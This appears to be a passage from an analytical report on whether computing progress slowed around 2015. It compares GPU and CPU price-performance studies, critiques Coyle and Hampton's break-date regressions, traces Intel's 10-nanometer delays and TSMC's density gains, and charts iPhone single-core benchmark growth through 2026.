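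The price of single-precision arithmetic fell 13 percent a year between 2011 and 2020, a rate at which a tenfold fall takes 17 years (95 percent confidence interval 16.3 to 18.1 years). A tenfold fall takes 10 years at the rate for half precision and about 4.5 years at the rate for half-precision multiply-add, which is almost the old pace. Cryptocurrency miners had driven up GPU prices in 2017, but ending the single-precision series in 2016 lowered its estimate only from 17 years to 16.

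Bergal suspected that part of the faster progress was a one-time gain. The circuits for each type of arithmetic share the area of a chip, so when designers give more of it to half precision, which is used to train neural networks, the price of half-precision computing falls quickly until they have no more area to reassign. The 2017 study had found the reverse for double precision, which uses 64 bits per number. Its performance per dollar did not improve for five years and then got worse, probably because GPU makers had given the space to single precision.

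*Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports a more favorable trend. Epoch AI combined two datasets to cover 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Single-precision speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew tenfold every 8.2 years. Epoch AI found no significant difference for half precision. It considered Bergal's multiply-add estimate unreliable because, by its count, she had fitted the trend to only nine data points.

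| Study | Measure | Years | Time for a tenfold gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs, PassMark score | 2011–2017 | 12 years |
| Bergal | CPUs, Geekbench multi-core score | 2006–2020 | 16 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs, single precision | 2011–2020 | 17 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs, half precision | 2015–2020 | 10 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs, half-precision multiply-add | 2015–2020 | 4.5 years |
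| Epoch AI | All GPUs, single precision | 2006–2021 | 8.2 years |
| Epoch AI | Best-value GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 9.8 years |

AI Impacts' and Epoch AI's estimates for single precision differ by a factor of two, partly because AI Impacts followed the cheapest computing on sale, while Epoch AI fitted its line to every model. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value GPU of each month, a tenfold gain took 9.8 years, which explains some of the difference. The starting date also affects the estimates. Using launch prices, AI Impacts found that a tenfold fall took 12.5 years starting from late 2007 and 13.5 years starting from 2011.

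None of these GPU series shows the four-year pace for single precision, even in its earliest years. The gap between "four years" and "twelve years" is therefore partly a difference between CPUs in the 1990s and GPUs in the 2010s.

### Coyle and Hampton's test of 2015

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), University of Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton ran the most direct test of whether 2015 was a turning point. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain why productivity growth had slowed in many countries since the mid-2000s. They used the method from Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) and extended his series to 2022.

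Coyle and Hampton took performance from SPEC's 2000, 2006 and 2017 benchmark sets, using separate speed and throughput scores for integer programs and for floating-point programs, which work with decimal numbers. They looked up each processor's price and converted it into a yearly cost. At 10 percent interest and 10 percent depreciation, a $500 processor costs $100 a year, or 5 cents an hour if it runs for 2,000 hours. Dividing the hourly cost by the benchmark score gives the cost of a fixed amount of computation. The interest rate and the hours don't affect the trend as long as they stay constant. When they let the interest rate fall gradually from 10 to 3 percent, costs fell slightly faster in every period, but the slowdown after 2015 remained.

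Their regression fits a line that can bend at two dates:

log₁₀(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × Year + β₂ × D2005 + β₃ × D2015 + ε.

D2005 is zero until 2005 and then counts the years since, so it is 1 in 2006 and 2 in 2007. D2015 counts the years since 2015 in the same way. ε is the error, the part of a processor's cost that the line doesn't explain. The slope is β₁ before 2005, β₁ + β₂ between 2005 and 2015, and β₁ + β₂ + β₃ after 2015. If β₃ is zero, the slope didn't change in 2015. If it is positive, costs fell more slowly from then on.

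For integer throughput the estimates are −0.254, 0.145 and 0.058, so the slopes for the three periods are −0.254, −0.109 and −0.051. The slopes are exponents of 10, so each year's cost in the first period was 10^−0.254 = 0.56 of the previous year's, a fall of 44 percent. In the next two periods the cost fell 22 and 11 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton multiply the slopes by 100 and label them percentages, so their table has 25.4 where the ordinary annual rate would be 44. All rates below are ordinary annual rates.

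Coyle and Hampton also fitted the same kind of line to performance alone, with 4,902 to 7,921 observations for each benchmark.

| Growth in score per year | Before 2005 | 2005–2015 | After 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer speed | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| Floating-point speed | 36% | 25% | 14% |
| Integer throughput | 32% | 42% | 20% |
| Floating-point throughput | 22% | 39% | 19% |

Speed improved more slowly after 2005, and more slowly still after 2015. Throughput improved faster after 2005, as designers added cores, and its growth slowed only after 2015. One would expect this pattern from the end of Dennard scaling, which held back the single core first. The last figure for integer speed equals the revised rate that Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis give for the years since 2015, so it also serves as a check on the SPECint record.

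Coyle and Hampton found prices for only about one in 25 of these observations, which left 204 to 299 per benchmark for the price regressions. The table gives the annual fall in cost, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses. A minus sign means costs rose.

| Benchmark (observations) | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer throughput (299) | 44% (37 to 51) | 22% (19 to 25) | 11% (9 to 13) |
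| Floating-point throughput (281) | 45% (37 to 52) | 21% (18 to 24) | 9% (6 to 12) |
| Integer speed (204) | 22% (12 to 31) | 13% (9 to 17) | 5% (−2 to 12) |
| Floating-point speed (208) | 30% (21 to 38) | 17% (14 to 21) | −15% (−21 to −9) |
| Average of the four | 36% (32 to 40) | 19% (17 to 20) | 3% (1 to 6) |

The slowdown after 2015 is statistically significant on three of the four benchmarks. The exception is integer speed, the one closest to what a laptop user notices. Its price fell less than half as fast after 2015, but the estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain the change. This result is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because growth in integer speed slowed significantly in the performance regression, which had 25 times as many observations.

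For throughput, the two slowdowns seem to have had different causes. The change in the cost of throughput is the change in system prices minus the change in performance. Between 2005 and 2015 integer throughput grew faster than before, but its cost fell only half as fast as before, so the prices of the systems in the sample must have gone from falling to rising. Buyers were getting more throughput partly by paying for bigger machines. After 2015 throughput growth itself fell by half. This comparison assumes that the few systems with known prices improved about as fast as the rest.

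Before 2005, integer throughput per dollar grew tenfold about every 3.9 years, almost exactly the earlier pace that AI Impacts found. Growth slowed to tenfold every 9 years over the next decade, and to tenfold every 20 years after 2015. With these break dates, Coyle and Hampton's data, like AI Impacts', show that much of the slowdown came before 2015, but they also show a further slowdown afterward, which AI Impacts' estimates do not.

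### The benchmark that got more expensive

The average in the last row of the table is misleading for the years after 2015, because the cost of floating-point speed rose 15 percent a year while the other three costs fell. Without floating-point speed, the average decline after 2015 is 9 percent a year instead of 3. At 9 percent, a dollar would buy 1.9 times as much computing after seven years, compared with 1.25 times at the published average. The decline still slowed sharply, from 19 to 9 percent a year, but it did not come close to stopping.

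Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing raised the prices of chips with good floating-point performance, and that shortages during the pandemic raised them further. These explanations do not easily explain why the cost of floating-point throughput, which measures the same kind of arithmetic, kept falling.

Another possible cause is an error in joining the benchmark sets. Coyle and Hampton link the 2006 and 2017 sets through a single Cisco server. It scored 83 on integer speed in the 2006 set and 9.86 in the 2017 set, so they multiply every 2017 integer speed score by 8.4. Its floating-point speed scores were 153 and 116, which give a multiplier of only 1.3. The server probably scored so well on the newer floating-point set because SPEC now lets a "speed" program use many cores. A cheaper machine with few cores can't gain as much, so the low multiplier would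 greatly understate its speed and greatly overstate the price of its computing. It's unclear whether this explains the whole rise, but an estimate that depends on one server shouldn't get a quarter of the weight in an average.

### The choice of break dates

Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 before they ran the regressions. They picked 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended at about that time. They say they picked 2015 to make the periods roughly equal in length. They used the same dates for every benchmark so that they could compare the results. An algorithm that searched for the best-fitting dates would have found different ones for each benchmark.

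A significant β₃ therefore means that the average slope after 2015 differed from the average slope in the decade before, but the trend need not have changed in 2015. Suppose costs fell 21 percent a year until 2012 and 4.5 percent a year after that. The average decline between 2005 and 2015 would be about 16 percent a year, because that decade contains seven fast years and three slow ones. A regression with its break fixed in 2015 would show the decline slowing from about 16 to 4.5 percent a year, and with enough data that difference would be highly significant, even though the trend changed in 2012.

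In an appendix, Coyle and Hampton repeat the analysis with breaks in 2006, 2013 and 2017, which they took from percentiles of the data.

| Annual fall in cost | Before 2006 | 2006–2013 | 2013–2017 | 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer throughput | 35% | 29% | 2% | 21% |
| Integer speed | 20% | 17% | −3% | 13% |
| Average of four benchmarks | 29% | 25% | −5% | 14% |

With these dates, the slowdown of the mid-2000s nearly disappears. Costs stop falling between 2013 and 2017 (the average rise of 5 percent isn't significantly different from zero), then fall again at a little over half the earlier pace. The single slow period after 2015 in the main analysis thus combines the end of this stall with the partial recovery that followed.

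This version fits the data slightly better on all four benchmarks, even after a correction for its extra break. On floating-point speed, for example, the line explains 68 percent of the variation in cost, up from 64 percent. The recovery is also consistent with the SPECint record, in which Intel's stall ended and AMD returned to the high end in 2017.

The same pattern could also come from the link between SPEC's 2006 and 2017 benchmark sets. If that link makes newer machines look slower than they were, costs will seem to jump around 2017. The fitted line can bend at a break but can't jump, so it can follow the rise only by flattening beforehand and falling more steeply afterward. Bergal's Geekbench series needs no such link, and a smooth curve fitted it well through those years, which is some reason to doubt that the stall was quite as complete as the SPEC data suggest.

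Coyle and Hampton's accounts of the timing vary. They write in their abstract that the decline has slowed "since the mid-2010s, but not earlier". That contradicts their main table, where the average annual decline drops from 36 to 19 percent after 2005, a change about as large in percentage points as the one after 2015. The claim fits the appendix better. The abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, puts the start of the slowdown at 2010. Hampton (2023) mentions both "a slight slowdown around 2010" and one since 2015 in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*. The same research therefore supports a slowdown starting in 2005, 2010, 2013 or 2015, depending on the table or summary.

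Coyle and Hampton argue that slower progress in computing can't have caused the productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s, because it began about a decade later. This argument works if the breaks are in 2006, 2013 and 2017, but if they are in 2005 and 2015, the price of computing starts to fall more slowly just when productivity growth slows. Their other argument, which depends less on timing, is that computing kept getting cheaper so quickly that a lack of it is unlikely to have held firms back.

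### GPUs and the combined index

Coyle and Hampton applied the same method to Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, with a single break in 2015, and report declines of 14.2 a year before the break and 8.1 after it. Converting these to ordinary rates requires the base of the logarithm, which their GPU equation doesn't give. Epoch AI's own line through the same data has a slope of 0.122 powers of ten a year, which should lie between the slopes of the two periods. It does if the logarithms are base 10, because the two slopes are then 0.142 and 0.081. With natural logarithms, they would be only 0.062 and 0.035 powers of ten, both far too low. The GPU regression therefore uses base 10 as well.

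The cost of GPU computing fell 28 percent a year before 2015 (95 percent interval 25 to 31) and 17 percent a year afterward (11 to 23). The later rate was almost as fast as the decline in CPU costs during the previous decade. If the breaks are placed in 2013 and 2017 instead, GPU costs fell 28 percent a year before 2013, 24 percent a year between the breaks, and 13 percent a year after 2017. The decline in GPU costs therefore kept most of its speed while the decline in CPU costs stalled, and slowed just as the CPU decline recovered. The data end in 2021, during a chip shortage and before the AI chips of 2023 and later, whose prices need separate analysis.

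How much the fall in the overall price of computing slowed depends on the share of computing done on GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for that share, so they built three combined indices. Two assume a GPU share of 1 percent in 2006, growing by 10 percent a year in one index and 30 percent in the other. The third uses the trend in GPUs' share of the performance of the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

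| GPU share at the end | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CPUs only) | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| 5% (growing 10% a year) | 36% | 19% | 4% |
| 45% (Top500) | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| 50% (growing 30% a year) | 36% | 19% | 17% |

If GPUs do half of all computing by the end of the period, the slowdown after 2015 almost disappears, and the only large slowdown is the one after 2005. If they do a twentieth, progress almost stops after 2015. Hampton calculates that computing became about 100 times cheaper after 2000 on conservative assumptions about GPUs, and about 300 times cheaper if their use grew quickly.

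Part of that difference comes from how the index works. With the fastest growth in GPU use, the combined cost falls slightly faster after 2015 than the cost of either CPUs or GPUs, because the index keeps shifting weight from the more expensive type of computing to the cheaper one. For example, if a unit of work costs $10 on a CPU and $1 on a GPU, and neither price changes, raising the GPU share from 10 to 50 percent lowers the average cost from $9.10 to $5.50, or 40 percent. A company that can move its work to GPUs does save this money, but a person waiting for a spreadsheet to recalculate on one core does not, so the CPU figures are the relevant ones for that person.

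The combined index also depends on the break dates. With breaks in 2006, 2013 and 2017, the version with the fastest GPU growth falls 25 percent a year until 2013, 1 percent a year until 2017, and then 25 percent a year again. That would mean the slowdown lasted four years, after which the cost of computing fell as fast as before.

### Cloud prices

Many companies rent computers instead of buying them. Coyle and Hampton tracked the hourly price of two popular sizes of Amazon cloud server in Britain from 2010 to 2022, adjusting for inflation and hardware improvements. Hampton puts the fall over a decade at more than 90 percent. Prices dropped fastest around the end of 2013, when new competitors were entering the British market, and have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

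The timing of this other apparent slowdown around 2015 probably has more to do with competition than with chips. A price war makes rents fall quickly, and when it ends they fall more slowly, whatever is happening to processors. Rents for a given server can also keep falling when its hardware doesn't improve. AI Impacts noted that one large Amazon server, rented for three years and paid for in advance, cost $1.17 an hour in about April 2015 and $0.62 in October 2017. The price fell roughly 22 percent a year, in the middle of the period when Coyle and Hampton's CPU costs had stopped falling.

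## Engineering records: transistors, clock speeds and delayed factories

Benchmark scores and prices show only when progress slowed. Records of heat, transistors and factory schedules point to several causes, most of which were already holding back single-thread performance by 2011. The new cause in 2015 was that Intel failed to bring its next manufacturing process into use on time. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, AMD and others, kept to its schedule in those years.

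### Heat and clock speed

For decades the simplest way to speed up a program was to raise the clock speed, which went from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz in about forty years, according to Hennessy's *The End of Moore's Law* (2019). Nearly all of that rise came before 2004, when a Pentium 4 already ran at 3.2 gigahertz.

Heat stopped clock speeds from rising. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, and their power use is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If the voltage has to rise in step with the clock, a 20 percent faster clock takes 1.2³ = 1.73 times the power. Dennard scaling had allowed faster clocks by lowering the voltage. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt cut from its turn-on voltage. By the mid-2000s, designers could not lower the turn-on voltage much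 further without losing a large share of the power to leakage.

Clock speeds stalled around 2004, although Hennessy and Patterson write that Dennard scaling slowed significantly only in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2012. Clock speeds probably stalled first because desktop chips were already giving off about as much heat as a fan could remove, so even a small shortfall from Dennard's rule was enough to stop speeds from rising.

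### Instructions that can run at the same time

A core can also speed up a program by doing more in each cycle. It can execute several instructions at once if none of them needs another's result. Designers call this instruction-level parallelism. For example, a core can compute a + b and c + d together, but it can't multiply the two sums until it has both. By Hennessy's figures, early microprocessors needed 4 to 10 cycles for each instruction, while later ones complete 4 or more instructions per cycle.

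A core has to look ahead to find instructions that don't depend on one another, and this becomes wasteful. Hennessy and Patterson describe a typical core with up to 60 instructions in progress. About 15 of them are branches, where the program takes one of two paths depending on a result the core may not have yet. The core guesses the path and carries on. If it guesses each branch correctly 95 percent of the time, it gets all 15 right only 46 percent of the time. To get all 15 right 90 percent of the time, it has to guess each branch correctly 99.3 percent of the time. After a wrong guess, the core discards the work it did on the wrong path. On twelve SPEC integer programs, an Intel Core i7 wasted 19 percent of its instructions on average, and 39 percent on the worst program.

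A core that looks further ahead in a program encounters more branches, makes more wrong guesses and produces more heat. By Hennessy's figures, controlling a single instruction in such a core takes 20 to 40 picojoules of energy, while a 32-bit addition takes 0.1.

According to Hennessy and Patterson, instruction-level parallelism was the main source of design gains from 1986 to about 2002. Hennessy's slides extend this period to 2005. Progress continued after both dates. In Jeff Preshing's SPEC data, the Pentium G850 of 2011 did 4.3 times as much work per cycle as the Pentium 4 of 2004. This was partly because Intel had designed the Pentium 4 for a high clock speed, so it did little work per cycle, and partly because memory improved. Even so, gains in work per cycle kept mainstream processors improving for seven years after clock speeds stalled. This cause therefore set in gradually from the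 early 2000s.

### Extra cores

The physics that stopped clock speeds from rising made extra cores attractive. Two cores that each run at 80 percent of the clock speed and voltage use 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed, and together they can do 1.6 times the work. But a program that can't be divided between them runs on a single core that is 20 percent slower.

Even a program whose work is easy to split among cores wastes power when it runs on many of them. If 1 percent of its running time is serial, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 39 on 64 cores. All 64 draw power throughout, so about 40 percent of the energy is wasted. Hennessy and Patterson give a speedup of about 35 and a waste of 45 percent. When a chip can't get rid of the heat, it lowers its clock speed or turns off idle cores, which engineers call "dark silicon".

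| Cause | When it took effect | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage could hardly fall any further | 2004–2007, fully by 2012 | Clock speed |
| Looking ahead wasted more work and energy | Gradually from 2002–2005 | Work per cycle |
| Amdahl's law | Around 2011 | Gains from extra cores |
| Intel's next process came late | 2015–2019 | New core designs in PCs |

The date for Amdahl's law comes from Hennessy and Patterson's growth phases. It is the least certain of the dates, because the law limited every multicore chip from the start.

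### Intel's late factories

Intel had long followed a two-step cycle it called "tick-tock". It first moved an existing design to smaller transistors, then introduced a new design on those transistors. A new manufacturing process was due about every two years. Companies name each process after a length in nanometers, and a smaller number means a newer process with denser transistors.

The cycle was already slipping before 2015. Intel had promised to start making 14-nanometer chips in late 2013, but they barely appeared before the end of 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Cannonlake Chips Won't Arrive Until Second Half Of 2017*. On July 15, 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that "our cadence today is closer to 2.5 years than two" (Intel, *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2015). Intel planned to add a third family of 14-nanometer chips in 2016 and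 launch its first 10-nanometer chip in the second half of 2017.

Krzanich mainly blamed lithography, the step in which a factory prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The industry had been using the same wavelength of light for more than a decade. When a pattern is too fine to print in one pass with that light, the factory prints it in several, and each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error. Machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength, would need fewer passes, but Intel did not expect to have them in time for its 10-nanometer process.

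In its annual report for 2015, Intel confirmed it expected to "lengthen the amount of time" it used its 14- and 10-nanometer processes. AnandTech's *Intel's 'Tick-Tock' Seemingly Dead, Becomes 'Process-Architecture-Optimization'* described the new cycle, which added a third step to refine the existing design. Krzanich had said Intel would always strive to return to two years between processes, but the next interval grew far beyond two and a half.

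| When | Expected date of Intel's 10-nanometer chips |
|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Late 2016 or early 2017 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| Before April 2018 | Second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

The first row may understate Intel's delay. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* cites an early estimate of 2015 for the 10-nanometer chips. In April 2018, Intel (2018) reported that it was shipping them only in low volume and that volume production would shift to 2019. Krzanich said that yields, the share of chips that work, were improving more slowly than Intel had expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. The step from 14 to 10 nanometers thus took more than four years.

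Intel had planned its new core designs for the new transistors, so the delay held up both. The delay hardly hurt Intel at the time. Its revenue of $16.1 billion was a record for a first quarter.

### TSMC in the same years

In July 2015, TSMC and Samsung were both planning to mass-produce 10-nanometer chips by the end of 2016. They had closed the gap with Intel, according to Fox Business' *Intel Corp. Finally Comes Clean on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Issues*. Intel CEO Brian Krzanich responded to such comparisons by saying that companies define their processes differently and that Intel's lead wouldn't change dramatically. By April 2018, TSMC had released 10-nanometer chips and Samsung was producing its second generation, according to Engadget's *Intel delays Cannon Lake chips again* (2018).

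Krzanich was right about the names, since engineers generally consider Intel's 10-nanometer process about as dense as TSMC's 7-nanometer one, which makes those two the fairer comparison. But TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometers in the second quarter of 2018, while Intel was still struggling with yields. TSMC's first 7-nanometer process did not use EUV either, so the lack of EUV machines can't fully explain Intel's delay.

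The next table shows what TSMC's customers gained from three of its later steps. The dates come from TSMC, the gains for the 5-nanometer process from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*, and the gains for the 2-nanometer process from TrendForce (2026). Speed gains are at the same power, and "logic" means circuits that compute rather than store data.

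| Step | Volume production | Logic density | Density growth per year | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 7 nm | 2015 to 2018 | More than 3 times | About 44% | About 35% |
| 7 to 5 nm | 2018 to 2020 | 1.8 times | 34% | Up to 15% |
| 3 to 2 nm | 2022 to 2025 | Up to 1.2 times | Up to 6% | 10–15% |

During Intel's stall, TSMC's logic density doubled about every two years, the pace of Moore's law. In 2015, Hackaday concluded from delays at Intel that transistor counts could no longer double at that pace, but TSMC's record contradicted this for the next three years. Because TSMC made AMD's processors, AMD could offer PC buyers the denser transistors before Intel could.

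TSMC slowed down later, though the slowdown barely shows in its schedule. TSMC states that volume production at 2 nanometers began in 2025 "as planned". The company was never several years late, as Intel was, but the gain in density from each step shrank.

### Transistor density up to 2026

The table shows what a process can achieve, but a real chip also contains memory and other circuits that shrink less. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimeters, or about 190 per square millimeter. Apple's A14 phone chip of 2020 had 11.8 billion on 88 square millimeters, or 134 million per square millimeter. Density grew about 700,000-fold in 49 years, doubling every two and a half years. The densest chips in between follow nearly the same trend, with no lasting change in 2005 or 2015. As late as 2021, there was a good case that density growth had not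 slowed at all.

Hennessy and Patterson reached the opposite conclusion, writing that Moore's law began to slow around 2000 and that by 2018 chips were about 15 times behind its prediction. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of baseline. Doubling every two years for forty years gives a factor of 2²⁰, while doubling every two and a half years gives 2¹⁶, which is 16 times less. A steady trend slightly slower than Moore's law would therefore produce the whole gap without slowing down. Hennessy and Patterson also counted only Intel's processors, which were still at 14 nanometers in 2018.

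Transistor density grew much more slowly after 2020. By late 2025 the densest chips on sale, made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process, had only about 35 percent more transistors per square millimeter than Apple's chips of 2020. If the earlier trend had continued, density would have quadrupled. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortfall, because Apple's 2020 chips were above the long-run trend and density had often fallen below it just before a new process arrived.

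The 2-nanometer process seems unlikely to close the gap. For chips that mix logic with memory and other circuits, TrendForce reports a density gain of about 15 percent over the improved 3-nanometer process. Combined with the 35 percent, that gives about 1.55 times the density of 2020, while the old trend would give more than five times by 2026. TSMC can still make far more transistors in total. According to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), five factories were to begin ramping up 2-nanometer production in 2026, the most in the company's history.

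One reason for the slower growth is SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. TSMC and Intel both expect their newest processes to fit about 38 megabits of SRAM into a square millimeter, less than 20 percent more than before. SemiWiki, a chip industry website, wrote in 2024 that the shrinking of SRAM cells "has virtually stopped". Caches made of SRAM take up a third of the area of one Intel core on Hennessy's slides. If everything else shrinks to half its area and the caches don't shrink, the core still needs two-thirds of its old area, so density rises 1.5-fold instead of doubling.

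Progress in DRAM, a computer's main memory, slowed much earlier. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which needs a minimum surface area to hold the charge reliably, so makers have had to build them ever taller and thinner. Capacity per dollar stopped following its old exponential trend around 2010, and density has since doubled only about once a decade. This may partly explain why the memory in MacWright's laptops changed so little after 2013.

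Industry forecasts of when transistors will stop shrinking have kept changing. In March 2017, engineers working on the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems expected traditional scaling to end by about 2024, as Merritt reported in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (2017). A later edition of the roadmap set a 2028 target for wires with a half-pitch of 8 nanometers, meaning the centers of neighboring wires are 16 nanometers apart. The roadmap now sets that target for 2033 and a 7-nanometer target for 2034.

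The five-year delay could mean that shrinking has become too difficult, or that chip makers have found easier ways to save space. The roadmap gives some support to the second explanation. One space-saving method moves the power wires to the back of the chip, so each circuit takes up less area without any of its smallest parts shrinking. TechNode reports that TSMC will use this method in A16, its next process. But the small density gains since 2020 suggest that these savings have not yet made up for the slower shrinking.

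### Researchers per doubling

Even while chip density stayed on trend, keeping it there became more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) express the growth rate of density as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, doubling chip density at the customary pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher's productivity has fallen by the same factor.

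The calculation assumes a steady rate of doubling and measures how much work it took, so it does not show that chips were improving more slowly around 2015. It does show that the rate depends on growing research budgets. Research effort grew eighteen-fold over about 45 years, or between 6 and 7 percent a year. If research productivity kept falling at that rate while the number of researchers stayed constant, the growth rate of transistor density would halve in about a decade.

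The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that we should expect this pattern everywhere. Crop yields, life expectancy and economic growth have also improved at roughly constant rates while the number of researchers multiplied. If growth rose in proportion to researchers, he calculated, an economy that grew 2 percent a year in 1930 would now grow 50 percent a year. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, defended comparing percentage growth with the absolute number of researchers. He argued that a discovery that makes transistors 5 percent smaller gives the same percentage improvement on any chip, so a constant number of discoveries should produce constant percentage growth.

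Alexander's argument is a good reason not to read the 18-fold figure as a sign that semiconductor research had gone wrong. But it doesn't refute the finding that each doubling took more work, and he himself thought Moore's law was slowing by then. Factory costs add to the problem. A leading-edge factory could cost $20 billion by 2021, and Hennessy points out that, because of such costs, the fall in transistor prices had slowed even more than the growth in density.

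### From transistors to speed

None of these records measures the speed a user gets. TSMC's move from 16 to 7 nanometers more than tripled logic density but made the same circuit only about 35 percent faster. Designers can use the extra transistors for larger caches, a better core, more cores or graphics, and only some of these help a program that runs on one core.

Graphics chips turn extra transistors into speed much more effectively than CPUs do. Nvidia's RTX 3090 of 2020 has about 9.4 times as many transistors as its GTX 590 of 2011 and runs games about 5.4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, speed grew three-quarters as much as the transistor count. Going by its long-run trend, transistor density rose about 12-fold over the same nine years, while the record SPECint score for CPUs grew about 2.4-fold at the rates in Hennessy and Patterson's latest edition. The score therefore grew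 only about a third as much as density on the same scale, although density is not an exact substitute for the number of transistors in those CPUs.

Chips can also get faster without a new manufacturing process. The Intel chips that began raising the SPECint record again in 2017 and 2018 still used 14-nanometer transistors. Someone who looked only at Intel's factory schedule would have expected those years to be the worst of the stall.

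## Smartphones: benchmark scores, sales and replacement

The iPhone that Apple released in September 2015 had a processor core about two-thirds faster than the previous year's, a gain that no iPhone since has matched. Complaints in 2016 that phones had stopped improving were therefore not true of the processor. Growth in single-core speed slowed later, mostly between 2017 and 2020, but has still averaged 17 percent a year since 2015, nearly twice the rate for desktop processors. Phone sales peaked in 2016, too early for the slowdown in chip progress to be the cause.

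### Single-core scores from 2013 to 2026

EveryMac, a website that catalogs Apple hardware, averages the Geekbench scores that users upload in the weeks after each launch. Its *All iPhone Plus Benchmarks* (2026) and *All iPhone Pro Benchmarks* (2026) cover most of Apple's top phones since 2014. Both include Geekbench 4 results up to 2025, so almost all of these phones can be compared on one version of the test. That version times tasks such as data compression, image encoding and encryption.

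EveryMac's two lists omit the iPhone 5s and the iPhone XS, so the table gives each phone's average score from two users' runs in the public database of Geekbench (2025). Two runs are a small sample, but each phone's two scores differ by less than 1 percent, even though the 5s phones were twelve years old when tested.

The newest phone, the iPhone 18 Pro, has no Geekbench 4 average yet, so the last row is the 2025 score multiplied by 1.247, the ratio of the iPhone 18 Pro's Geekbench 6 score (4,695) to the iPhone 17 Pro's (3,765).

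| Year | iPhone (chip) | Single-core score | Points gained | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5s (A7) | 1,321 | | |
| 2014 | 6 Plus (A8) | 1,490 | 169 | 13% |
| 2015 | 6s Plus (A9) | 2,469 | 979 | 66% |
| 2016 | 7 Plus (A10) | 3,435 | 966 | 39% |
| 2017 | 8 Plus (A11) | 4,214 | 779 | 23% |
| 2018 | XS (A12) | 4,842 | 628 | 15% |
| 2019 | 11 Pro (A13) | 5,475 | 633 | 13% |
| 2020 | 12 Pro (A14) | 6,518 | 1,043 | 19% |
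| 2021 | 13 Pro (A15) | 7,453 | 935 | 14% |
| 2022 | 14 Pro (A16) | 8,102 | 649 | 9% |
| 2023 | 15 Pro (A17 Pro) | 9,072 | 970 | 12% |
| 2024 | 16 Pro (A18 Pro) | 10,020 | 948 | 10% |
| 2025 | 17 Pro (A19 Pro) | 11,569 | 1,549 | 15% |
| 2026 | 18 Pro (A20 Pro) | about 14,430 | about 2,860 | 25% |

The score rose every year, but for most of the series the growth rate fell. The iPhone 7 Plus gained 966 points over its predecessor, or 39 percent. The 13 Pro gained 935 points, but this was only 14 percent because its predecessor already scored 2.6 times as high as the 7 Plus's predecessor. A 39 percent gain would have been about 2,550 points. From 2015 to 2024, the series looks more like a straight line, rising by about 840 points a year, than an exponential curve.

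Switching between versions of Geekbench can hide this pattern. The iPhone 14 Pro scores 1,886 on Geekbench 5 and 2,624 on Geekbench 6, so a chart that changed versions at that phone would show a 39 percent jump with no change in hardware. Growth within each version was modest, at 9 percent from the 13 Pro to the 14 Pro on Geekbench 5 and 26 percent over the next two generations on Geekbench 6, or about 12 percent per generation.

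### When growth slowed

Growth averaged 37 percent a year between 2013 and 2015 and 17 percent between 2015 and 2026. The comparison seems to put a break in 2015, but it has the same weakness as Coyle and Hampton's regressions, which fixed their break dates in advance. Dividing the later years gives a different picture:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 37% | 2.2 years |
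| 2015–2018 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 2018–2024 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| 2024–2026 | 20% | 3.8 years |

The first period contains only two new phones, one with a small gain and one with a huge gain. Older records suggest that growth had been even faster before that. EveryMac's *How fast are the iPhone 5c and iPhone 5s* (2013) reports that the 5s was about 12 times as fast as the iPhone 4 of 2010 on Geekbench 3. This appears to be an all-core score, and the 5s had two cores while the iPhone 4 had one. Even if the second core doubled the score, each core became about six times as fast in a little over three years, or about 74 percent faster each year. Growth therefore fell in stages from 2013 until the early 2020s, with no single break.

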